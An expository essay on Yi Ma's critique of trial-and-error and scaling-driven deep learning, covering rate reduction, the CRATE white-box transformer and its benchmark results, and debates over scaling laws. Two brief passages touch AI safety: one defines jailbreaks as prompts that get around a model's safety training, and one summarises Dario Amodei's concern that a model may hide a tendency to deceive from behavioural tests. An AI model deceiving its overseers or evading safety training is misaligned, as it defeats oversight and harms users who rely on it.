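# Yi Ma's critique of black-box scaling and trial-and-error deep learning

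## Who Yi Ma is and why he objects to trial-and-error design

Yi Ma (马毅) is a computer scientist who directs the School of Computing and Data Science at the University of Hong Kong. He studies the mathematics of deep learning, the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. He objects that researchers find their designs by trying many and keeping what works, then improve them mostly by making them larger, because they lack first principles from which to derive a design. He thinks such principles exist, and that research should return to the questions about them that Norbert Wiener, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing opened between the 1930s and the 1950s.

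Ma trained in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course by feeding its errors back into it. His early research in computer vision, on how several pictures of a scene determine its three-dimensional shape, became the subject of the first of his four books. He then worked on sparse and low-dimensional models, which are based on the idea that data containing many numbers often has few degrees of freedom. For example, each frame of a film of a door swinging open has millions of pixels, but the door's angle determines them all. Researchers in this area start from a stated assumption, such as that a signal combines only a few known patterns, then work out an algorithm to find those patterns and prove when it will succeed.

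In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025), a podcast interview, Ma said he began studying deep networks more closely when he returned to the University of California, Berkeley, as a professor about eight years earlier. Practitioners had found that it helped to switch off random parts of a network during training, or to rescale the numbers passing through it, and he wanted to know why. He moved to Hong Kong about two years before the interview and kept a visiting post at Berkeley. HKU (2026) also lists him as Chair Professor of Artificial Intelligence.

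### What makes a network a black box

The basic unit of a deep network is the artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Many neurons side by side make a layer. A deep network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The largest networks have billions of weights or more.

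Those weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The developer feeds in an example, such as a photograph labeled "apple", and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples. This is called "end-to-end" training. The loss depends only on the final output, and the procedure adjusts all the layers together without anyone specifying what each layer should compute.

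The result is a black box in the sense that anyone with the file can read every weight, and anyone can measure how often the answers are right, but neither explains what a given layer is for.

Training also doesn't determine the network's design. People choose the number of layers, the function φ and the pattern of connections largely by experiment. *An Informal Introduction*, the first chapter of Ma's co-written textbook, recounts that Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the ReLU in 1969, but it came into wide use only in the last decade or so. AlexNet, the network that drew general attention to deep learning in 2012, used the ReLU in place of an older function and was otherwise much like a bigger version of the LeNet of 1989. The ReLU had been available for forty years, but the field had no theory that would have led anyone to use it.

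### The complaint of 2022

*On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) is the fullest early statement of Ma's objection. He wrote it with Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, and Heung-Yeung Shum, a computer scientist then at the International Digital Economy Academy in Shenzhen. They described the previous decade's progress as a "brute-force engineering approach" that trained "tried-and-tested" designs at growing cost, and they listed its failures.

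Neural collapse affects networks that sort inputs into classes. If training continues long enough, the last layer's outputs for all the photographs of one class converge to nearly a single point. A red apple on a table and a green one on a tree end up with almost the same description, and nobody could redraw either photograph from it. Ma and his co-authors attribute this to the standard loss, which rewards only the correct label. That seems right, but whether the collapse is a failure depends on what the network is for. Vardan Papyan and colleagues, who named the effect in 2020, associated it with better generalisation and robustness, and Ma and his co-authors allow in a footnote that earlier layers may hold richer features. The problem is also less central than it was, because the large models of 2025 and 2026 learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text or removing noise from images,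 and much less by classifying photographs.

The history of mode collapse is more favourable to Ma. Mode collapse affects generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 method in which one network, the generator, produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image that the second network classifies as real, such as only 1s and 7s after training on handwritten digits. There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble in training. With a suitable loss, the generator is in effect minimising a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon distance between the real and the generated images. If both sets lie on thin surfaces in a space of millions of dimensions, and the surfaces do not overlap, that distance stays at its maximum, log 2, however close together they are, so it does not indicate how the generator should change.

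Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have since replaced GANs as the mainstream way to generate images. *An Informal Introduction* traces them to existing mathematics, including a denoising formula that statisticians had in the 1950s. So theory helped to overcome one of the failures on the list. But Ma's own account of diffusion had to change. In 2022 he and his co-authors named it among the popular methods that do not identify low-dimensional structure in data, but by 2025 the textbook presented denoising as a way to find that structure.

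Catastrophic forgetting is older than either. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a network trained on one task and then on a second loses its ability to do the first. Gradient descent on the second task changes whatever weights lower the new loss, including the ones the first task relied on, and the new loss doesn't measure performance on the first task. Developers of language models mostly work around this. They mix all their training data together, freeze the weights before release, and supply later information as text for the model to read. Further training on a narrow set of examples can still erode other abilities.

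The last complaint is that networks are fragile. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly can change a network's answer, and an attacker can compute a change, too faint for a person to see, that makes a correct answer wrong. More varied training data has helped with ordinary shifts and rotations, but deliberate attacks remain a problem. Language models face a similar attack in "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

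Ma and colleagues proposed that "a fundamental reason" for these failures is the lack of a systematic understanding of how intelligent systems work. They presented this as a hypothesis and said they were offering a perspective rather than a technical justification of every claim. It fits mode collapse well but forgetting badly, because researchers have understood the basic mechanism of forgetting for decades without finding a general cure. Fragility may also have a more specific cause. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label, so networks use them. If so, part of the trouble lies in the data and in what the loss rewards. Ma could fairly reply that principles are meant to guide the choice of what to reward, but then "missing principles" covers nearly any flaw in an objective and explains less. Someone could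 settle the question by deriving a network of useful size from the principles and showing that it does not have these failures.

Ma and his co-authors propose two principles, parsimony and self-consistency. Parsimony concerns what to learn. An intelligent system should find the low-dimensional structure in what it observes and store it in a compact, organised form. Self-consistency concerns how to learn it. The system should regenerate what it observed from its stored version, compare the two, and reduce the discrepancy. Ma and his co-authors insist on using both principles together, because a perfect recording is self-consistent but compresses nothing and so finds no structure, while a classifier that reduces every apple to the word "apple" is compact but cannot regenerate what it observed. Ma's group has turned parsimony into a formula, called rate reduction, and derived networks from it.

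### Mutation and selection

Ma compares the way AI research currently works to the evolution of early life. In *An Informal Introduction*, he and his co-authors write that early life learned about its environment through random mutation and natural selection. Genes stored the knowledge, individuals could learn very little, and the process was "extremely slow, costly, and unpredictable". Animals with nervous systems appeared some 550 million years ago and could learn from their own errors within a lifetime, which was far more efficient. A footnote points out an "uncanny similarity" between early evolution and the development of large language models. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Ma said more bluntly that many groups try things without a principle, "the lucky ones survive", and everyone else then copies them. When students ask him what stage artificial intelligence has reached, he tells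 them it is at the stage of early life.

The comparison captures the waste of trial and error but overstates its randomness, and the best evidence for this comes from Ma's own paper. Ma and his colleagues point out that automated searches, in which a computer tries out network designs more or less at random, had produced no architecture that works well across general tasks. People designed the successful ones, and they had reasons even if they had no theory. Fukushima modelled his 1980 network on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, and that line of work led to LeNet and AlexNet. Ma and his co-authors speculate that the successful designs survived because each was better than the last at imitating a step-by-step procedure for compressing data. If they are right, trial and error was slowly leading the engineers towards a real principle.

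### How the complaint changed

Ma's textbook, *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, first appeared on 18 August 2025. In its preface, he and his co-authors describe their deductive method as "in direct contrast, and highly complementary" to the dominant one, which they call inductive and trial-and-error. "Contrast" could suggest that trial and error is a mistake, while "complementary" suggests that researchers can find what works by experiment, then use theory to explain it and develop something better. Most of the book fits the second reading, since it takes networks that practitioners had already found and reinterprets them as procedures for compression.

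The ambition narrowed as well. In the *Preface*, the authors hoped for a first attempt at "a Mathematical Theory of Intelligence". About six months later, the *Preface to Version 2.0* announced a new title, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, with the alternative title *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*, and a rewritten last chapter meant to separate what the authors have understood about intelligence from what they have not. Ma made a similar change between two talks titled *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*. In his abstract for the first, an invited talk at ICLR in April 2025, he offered a framework that would reveal the "limitations" of current practice and might guide work towards "true intelligence". In his 2026 abstract for the ICML talk, he changed this to "both capabilities and limitations" and qualified the goal with "at least at the level for a predictive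 and generative memory", which makes the later version easier to defend.

### The alchemy dispute

The field had already debated this in public. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his acceptance speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemy had worked and had produced metallurgy and glass-making, but added that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He said alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted systems used in health care to have a firmer foundation.

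Yann LeCun, who had built LeNet and led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering usually comes before the theory that explains it, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was missing, even though the networks worked.

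One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network that makes training faster. Its inventors said it works by steadying the inputs each layer receives as earlier layers change. Rahimi asked where the evidence was. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that the technique still helped when they deliberately made those inputs unsteady again, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. This supported Rahimi's criticism, though LeCun could point out that batch normalisation had been speeding up training all along.

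LeCun's warning is a real difficulty for Ma, and Ma's own textbook contains the details. According to *An Informal Introduction*, support vector machines displaced neural networks for classification in the 1990s because they had a rigorous statistical theory and efficient algorithms. Yet it was neural networks that led to today's systems. Ma gave a possible answer on Machine Learning Street Talk, in a different context. He said that much machine-learning theory proves bounds for the worst case, whereas intelligence in nature looks first for whatever is easiest to learn. On that view, the trouble in the 1990s was that the theory addressed the wrong problems. This is plausible, but it is much easier to say after experiments have shown which problems were the right ones.

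Ma agrees with LeCun more than his rhetoric suggests. In the same interval of the debate over theory and practice, both describe science as starting with observation, and in the same interview Ma said that hypotheses and then testable deductions follow. They disagree about whether the observing has gone on long enough. The HKU School of Computing and Data Science's *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2025) uses Rahimi's term when it describes the aim of Ma's book as an explanation closer to theoretical physics than to "alchemy". But LeCun's examples also allow for theory to improve existing technology, as thermodynamics improved the steam engine. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, the guest on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), has a different objection. He thinks deep learning is less mysterious than people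 commonly suppose, in which case the gap Ma wants to fill is smaller than Ma suggests.

### Hype and fear

Ma and his co-authors also give a social reason for their project. They write in the *Preface* that poor understanding of powerful AI systems "has led to increasing hype and fears in society". The claim about hype connects with Ma's frequent point that people mistake a model's fluent text for understanding, when nobody has shown that the mechanism amounts to understanding. They don't argue separately for the claim about fear, but presumably they think that people who cannot say what a system does will imagine the worst.

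Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that people are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers do not understand their own systems. Because nobody can read a model's workings, nobody can rule out that it has picked up a tendency to deceive, and testing its behaviour may not reveal one. In Amodei's view, the alarm should last until someone can look inside.

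The two claims are partly compatible, since ignorance can both breed exaggerated fears and be dangerous in itself. But Ma's sentence is about where the fear comes from, not whether it is justified. A proper theory of these systems might calm people down, or it might give them something more definite to worry about. The two men also favor different remedies. Amodei wants tools for examining the networks that companies have already trained, while Ma would rather build networks whose layers have a known purpose from the start.

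## Deriving a network from a stated objective, and how well it works

Ma's complaint about trial and error is persuasive only if there is another way to design a network. Since 2020, his group has defined a measure of how well organised a set of features is, then built networks whose layers increase it. These networks work, but they perform worse than standard designs in most direct comparisons, and one important step of the derivation fails when checked.

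### Coding rate and rate reduction

A network turns each input into a feature, which is a list of d numbers. Suppose n features stand side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. Their coding rate estimates how many bits it takes, on average, to record one of them with an error of about ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + αZZᵀ), where α = d/(nε²)

The matrix ZZᵀ describes how far the features spread in each direction. Each eigenvalue λ measures the spread along one of the matrix's main directions, and that direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + αλ) bits. Features that fill many directions take more bits to record than features along a single line. Ma and colleagues use this formula because the equivalent quantity is intractable for most distributions but has a simple form for Gaussian ones.

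Rate reduction is the coding rate of all the features together minus the average coding rate of the separate classes:

ΔR = R(all features) − average of R(each class)

The rate reduction ΔR is large when the classes together occupy a large volume but each occupies little by itself. Suppose two equal classes of features lie in the plane, all of length 1, with d = 2 and ε² = 1/3. If both classes lie on the same line, αZZᵀ has eigenvalues 6 and 0, so R = ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.40 bits. Each class has the same rate, so ΔR = 0, and knowing a feature's class saves no bits. If the classes lie on perpendicular lines, both eigenvalues are 3 and R = ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Each class still has a rate of about 1.40 bits, so ΔR is about 0.60 bits. The features must keep a fixed length, because otherwise a network could raise ΔR just by scaling them up.

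Maximising rate reduction is meant to avoid neural collapse. The score is highest when each class spreads almost evenly through its own subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent), so differences within a class, such as those between two apples, can be preserved.

### How a gradient step becomes a layer

Unrolled optimisation turns the stated objective into a network. An optimisation algorithm improves a score by repeating a small step, and each layer of the network performs one of those steps. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun built a network this way in 2010 for a different objective.

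*ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and You, 2021) applied this approach to rate reduction. The gradient of R is α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹Z, where the inverse matrix shrinks the features least in the directions they use least. If the two lines of the example start 60° apart, the eigenvalues of αZZᵀ are 4.5 along the direction midway between the lines and 1.5 across it, so the inverse matrix multiplies the features by about 0.18 and 0.40. The gradient therefore pushes the features relatively more across that direction than along it, which widens the angle between the lines. If one also subtracts the gradients for the separate classes, takes a step of size 1/α and restores every feature to length 1, the angle grows to about 70° and ΔR rises from 0.49 to 0.55 bits.

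The operations in that step look a lot like a layer of a modern network. The layer multiplies the features by one matrix that expands the whole set and by a matrix for each class that compresses that class. A softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to one, estimates which class a new input belongs to. The layer then adds the result to its input, as the 2015 ResNet design does, and rescales the sum. The group had already reported in *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) that the matrices are computed directly from the training features, layer by layer, without backpropagation.

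The best result of this approach is that it derives convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Fukushima and LeCun built convolution into their networks, whereas in ReduNet it follows from the objective and the requirement that shifting an image not change its class. But each layer requires inverting a matrix, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets, and Ma said on Machine Learning Street Talk that ReduNet was not very practical.

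### The step from compression to attention

The transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. Its main operation, self-attention, compares every token with every other and mixes information between similar ones. Ma and colleagues derive a similar operation by replacing the inverse (I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ with the simpler I − αZZᵀ. The gradient then becomes α[Z − αZ(ZᵀZ)], where ZᵀZ contains the similarity of every pair of tokens.

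This replacement keeps the first two terms of the series 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …, which converges only if x is below 1. In the perpendicular example x is 3, so the exact factor is 1/4 = 0.25, but the approximation gives 1 − 3 = −2. Because the sign is wrong, a step meant to spread the features pulls them inwards, eight times as hard. More generally, for features of length 1 the eigenvalues of αZZᵀ average 1/ε², so they can all be below 1 only if ε is greater than 1. The permitted error would then be larger than the features, so every feature could be recorded as zero.

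The ReduNet layer follows from the objective, but the transformer layer only resembles a rough approximation to it. Ma and his co-authors also add learnable matrices that aren't in the gradient. They describe the idea that real transformers optimise rate reduction as a conjecture, which is fair.

### CRATE

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, turned the idea into a network people could train at a useful size. CRATE doesn't need class labels to define its groups. Each layer has several subspaces, which it learns from data, and the objective rewards tokens for lying close to them. The objective also penalises the number of nonzero entries in the features. Each layer performs two operations:

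- **Compression.** The layer projects the tokens onto each subspace, measures how similar they are there, and adds to each token a weighted average of the tokens like it. This is self-attention with one learned matrix where a standard transformer has three (the "query", "key" and "value" matrices).
- **Sparsification.** The layer rewrites each token as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. It adjusts the numbers, subtracts a threshold and sets anything negative to zero.

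Setting negative numbers to zero is the ReLU again. Here it follows from a known sparse-coding algorithm, but only because Yu and colleagues required the numbers to be non-negative, an idea they took from earlier networks.

They also acknowledge that the link between the second operation and the objective is heuristic, and that for simplicity they replaced a matrix specified by the derivation with one that training sets freely. Training also sets the subspaces and dictionaries, using backpropagation on the standard classification loss that Ma blames for neural collapse. The objective therefore determines the structure of the layers, but training doesn't directly optimize it.

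Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images. The comparison used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of photographs for which the network's top answer is right.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
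| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |

Ma and his coauthors call CRATE's results similar to those of vision transformers (ViTs) of similar size. That is reasonable at about 22 million parameters, where the gap is 1.6 points, but not at 6 million, where it is nearly 5. CRATE-Large scored slightly lower than ViT-Tiny despite having more than thirteen times as many parameters. The networks were closer after further training on smaller datasets. CRATE-Base reached 88.7% on a set of flower photographs, against 88.5% for ViT-Small, but scored 3.3 points lower on pets.

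### Making CRATE bigger

More than tripling CRATE's parameters from Base to Large had gained only half a point. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the sparsification block, which had an eighth as many parameters as the corresponding block of a standard transformer. Their version, CRATE-α, has a dictionary four times as large (a 5.3-point gain), a second dictionary for converting the result back (2.0 points) and a connection that adds the block's input to its output (0.7 points). Theory supported the larger dictionary, which brought the biggest gain. But all three changes made the block more like the standard one, and the second dictionary looks like ordinary trial and error.

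CRATE-α improves with size. After initial training on a larger set of photographs, the Large version reached 85.1% on ImageNet, but it needed 8-pixel patches, which produce many more tokens per image. With 16-pixel patches, the Base version scored 81.2%, while Yang and colleagues give 84.0% for the standard ViT-Base. They also trained a Huge version with about 527 million parameters to match images with captions. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, but a standard ViT-Huge did better in the same setup.

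Text was harder for CRATE-α. With 120 million parameters, it reached a loss of 3.14 on a standard collection of web pages, compared with 2.85 for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 23 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 17. Yang and colleagues had completed only 55% of the planned training, so the final gap might have been smaller.

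### Does the compression step compress?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked whether CRATE's layers behave as the derivation implies. They work at the Hong Kong school that Ma directs but weren't among CRATE's authors. They found that the compression operation, taken by itself, does the opposite of compressing.

The reason is that CRATE's layer leaves out part of the series approximation. The exact factor is 1/(1 + x), which is approximated as 1 − x. The layer also drops the 1 and keeps only −x, which has the wrong sign for every positive x. When Hu and colleagues ran 12 layers of this operation on random tokens, every layer raised the coding rate it was supposed to lower.

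They then trained several variants on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The network scored 43.4% exactly as Yu and colleagues had derived it, and 55.1% with the faulty sign reversed. I think this is the best evidence in the study for Ma's method, because Hu and colleagues could check the layer against the stated objective, and correcting it improved the score.

The remaining variants are less encouraging for Ma. Flipping a matrix in a way that no derivation calls for gave 60.6%, and the freely trained matrix that Yu and colleagues used gave 62.4%.

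The whole network behaved better than the single operation. In untrained networks, the full objective improved through roughly the first nine layers, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU does some of the compressing. During training, however, the objective got worse at almost every layer while the networks got better at their task. Yu and colleagues had reported the opposite effect of training, but they measured compression and sparsity separately and on ImageNet. The 2026 edition of Ma's textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, still reports that each layer consistently lowers the compression measure. Both findings could be right, since a trained layer may compress for reasons other than the formula used to justify it, in which case the measurement supports the objective but not the derivation.

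Hu and colleagues also found some value in the objective itself. They trained 64 networks of two widths. Among the narrower ones, the objective predicted the gap between training and test performance better than any other measure they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.445. Adding it to the training loss improved accuracy by 0.03 to 1.1 points. They caution that the experiments were small and covered only the CRATE family.

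### Newer derived designs

*Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids the faulty approximation by replacing the coding rate with an upper bound that needs only the spread of the tokens along a fixed set of axes. In the shared-line example, the bound equals the true 1.40 bits when the axes follow the line. When the axes are turned by 45°, the spread is 3 in each direction and the bound is 2 bits. The network learns the axes, and each layer aligns the tokens with them, which closes the gap between the bound and the true coding rate. The derivative of the bound contains 1/(1 + x) exactly, so the sign is correct.

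The resulting layer never compares pairs of tokens, so doubling the length of a text only doubles the computation, whereas standard attention would need four times as much. Wu and colleagues report performance comparable to that of standard transformers, and often better on long inputs. This is a better case for deriving networks than CRATE is, because the theory led to a design that differs from the standard one and needs less computation. However, Ma acknowledged on Machine Learning Street Talk that others had found attention substitutes with the same advantage, such as Mamba, by experiment.

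Ma's group has also used the coding rate to simplify DINO, Meta's method for training image networks without labels. DINO relies on several carefully tuned techniques to stop a network from giving every image the same output. A coding-rate term in the loss discourages this directly, because identical outputs have a low rate. Ma said the simplified method removes dozens of settings and performs better, at a scale of a few hundred million. But the coding rate is used here only in the training loss, and the network is still an ordinary vision transformer. For text, the *Preface to Version 2.0* announces a derivation of a causal CRATE, in which each token can use only the tokens before it, as a language model requires.

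Ma said in the same interview that CRATE is "very much on par" with ViT at similar parameter counts. CRATE's published results come close to parity only at about 22 million parameters, and only on images. The standard network performed better at around 120 million parameters on text and 527 million on images. In CRATE's defence, Ma says his group put little effort into engineering and could afford to test its designs only up to about the scale of GPT-2 or ImageNet, far below what companies use. That explains why nobody knows how a derived network would perform at industrial scale, but not why the original CRATE improved so little as it grew.

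### Explaining ordinary networks after training

Interpretability is another reason to want a white box. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), a longer CRATE paper with the same main title, claims that the network's internal features are much easier to interpret than those of black-box transformers. Ma said that individual attention heads in CRATE come to specialise in animals' legs, ears or faces, and that his group doesn't see this clearly in ViT.

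Yang and colleagues used an automatic method to outline objects in photographs from a network's features alone, and scored the outlines from 0 to 100. CRATE-Base scored 1.0 and the larger CRATE-α scored 1.4, compared with 0.4 for ViT-Base. The derived networks did better, but all of these scores are very low. Ordinary vision transformers can also develop features that pick out objects when trained with DINO, so the training method matters as well as the architecture.

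The rival approach is to take an ordinary network and work out what it has learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for a small transformer that adds numbers as on a clock face, and found that it represents the numbers as rotations and combines the rotations. For larger models, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They disagree about how much of this decomposition is necessary and how much they could read from individual neurons. The rival approach can be applied to models people already use, but it is not guaranteed to find everything that matters.

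Ma's approach doesn't remove the need for this work. In CRATE's derivation, a head is meant to compress tokens towards a subspace, but backpropagation determines which subspace. Ma's group had to look at the trained network to discover that a subspace represented legs. The two approaches share some mathematics, since a sparse autoencoder and CRATE-α's sparsification block both search an oversized dictionary for a few patterns. CRATE-α does this search inside the network, while a sparse autoencoder does it on a network that has already been trained.

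## Ma's case against brute-force scaling, and what scaling has since achieved

Ma thinks brute-force scaling wastes resources, favours the richest organisations, and produces stored knowledge without intelligence. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a method could have one of these faults without the others.

### Cost and access

In 2022, Ma and colleagues objected to the cost of ever-larger models and pointed to the ant as an alternative. They consider an ant more intelligent and independent than any legged robot, although it has only about a quarter of a million neurons. But most of an ant's behaviour is innate. It evolved through more than a hundred million years of mutation and selection, a process Ma himself calls brute force.

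Learning to drive is a fairer comparison. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours a young driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's driving model has covered. People evolved eyesight and a sense of space, but not the ability to drive, so much of that gap is probably real inefficiency.

Spending on computation has also grown greatly since 2022. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*).

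The high cost of scaling doesn't prove that it is wasteful, though. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Companies used the savings to train larger models. To show that scaling is wasteful, Ma would need a cheaper method that gets the same results, and his group's derived networks haven't done that at large sizes.

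His argument about access is stronger. "Intelligence should not be the privilege of the most resourceful," he and his co-authors wrote, and on Machine Learning Street Talk he said his group could test its designs on only a couple of hundred graphics cards. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau has the same worry. 龙 (2026) reported in *数学进入了一个新纪元* that Yau said a few American companies hold the best computing power for AI research and that Chinese scholars cannot use some of it.

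Ma's remedy is less convincing. He and his co-authors think anyone could build intelligent systems with the right principles. But if a principle made training ten times cheaper, the richest company could do ten times as much training for the same money. Universities probably benefit more from the free release of trained models. One of Ma's experiments, on cards and street directions, used a model whose weights Meta had published.

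### What scaling laws predict

The best argument for scaling is that its results are predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to predict the next token of a text. They found that, with enough data and training, the loss L falls steadily as the number of parameters N rises:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters.

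The loss is a logarithm, so a 16% reduction is a bigger improvement than it looks. Starting from a loss of 3.0, it lowers the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 20 equally likely tokens to about 12.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little compared with its total size. This counts against the hope of improving networks through a better theory of their design, although a very different kind of network might still have a better scaling exponent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, so in that respect they were less wasteful than small ones.

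In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice. Kaplan's analysis implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, for about the same computation. Their formula has a separate term for the number of training tokens D:

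L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

This gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan's simpler formula has no such minimum, so it must fail at some scale.

Chinchilla partly supports Ma because it showed that a leading laboratory had been wasting computation on models that were too large for their data. But DeepMind found the mistake by training hundreds of models and fitting a curve to the results, which is much closer to trial and error than to derivation.

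### Scaling and low-dimensional structure

Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed an explanation for why the loss follows a power law in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). Their explanation relies on the same low-dimensional structure that Ma studies.

Suppose the data has d degrees of freedom, so it lies on a d-dimensional surface. A network with N parameters can divide that surface into roughly N regions and fit a simple function in each.

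1. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d), because halving the width in every direction takes 2^d times as many regions.
2. If the network fits a straight-line approximation in each region, its error shrinks as the square of the width.
3. The loss shrinks as the square of the error, and therefore as the fourth power of the width.

Together, these relations give L ∝ N^(−4/d). For the film of a swinging door, where d is 1, doubling the parameters would cut the loss sixteenfold. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a d of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small artificial networks where they could control d. The relation fitted language less well. The dimension they measured in a GPT-type model was well above 53, and this is consistent with the theory only if 4/d is a minimum for the exponent.

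If this is even roughly right, scaling works because data has low-dimensional structure. Ma and his co-authors argued something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions earn. A video game can have millions of dimensions, but a few dozen or a few hundred features are typically enough to play it well. Ma and his co-authors called this the only reason reinforcement learning can scale.

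The formula also suggests that a better method could need far fewer parameters. If a network could ignore half of the 53 dimensions because they don't affect the next token, halving the loss would take about 100 times the parameters instead of 9,000 times. Ma's programme needs a result of this kind, but CRATE's published results don't show one.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, later overtook those systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers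 who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game.

Sutton's lesson doesn't clearly apply to Ma, because low-dimensionality is an assumption about data in general and Ma's networks still learn the details. But CRATE's history fits the lesson well. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the network did much better when it learned one of its matrices freely in training than when it followed the derivation exactly.

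Sutton himself has doubts about language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. They use huge amounts of computation but also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge, so he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He thinks this may become another example of the Bitter Lesson.

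Other prominent sceptics of scaling have played a large part in it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and now expects a return to research, "just with big computers". Transformer responds to the sceptics that scaling keeps working and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. Language models might therefore reach general intelligence before any alternative is ready.

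### Knowledge, intelligence and memorising

Ma's deepest objection would remain even if computation were free. In the interview, he used "knowledge" for what a system has accumulated and "intelligence" for its ability to acquire and revise that knowledge. Newton's mechanics is knowledge that fails at speeds near that of light, and physicists used intelligence to notice its failures and replace it. On this view, a system that had memorised everything people know could still fail in a situation nobody had described. *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, the closing chapter of Ma's textbook, states, "No knowledge, however much, is truly generalizable."

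The distinction is useful, but it doesn't establish which side a language model is on. A released model's weights are frozen, so it doesn't permanently learn from its mistakes. But it can read an error message and change its answer, and the change lasts as long as the message stays in the text it is reading.

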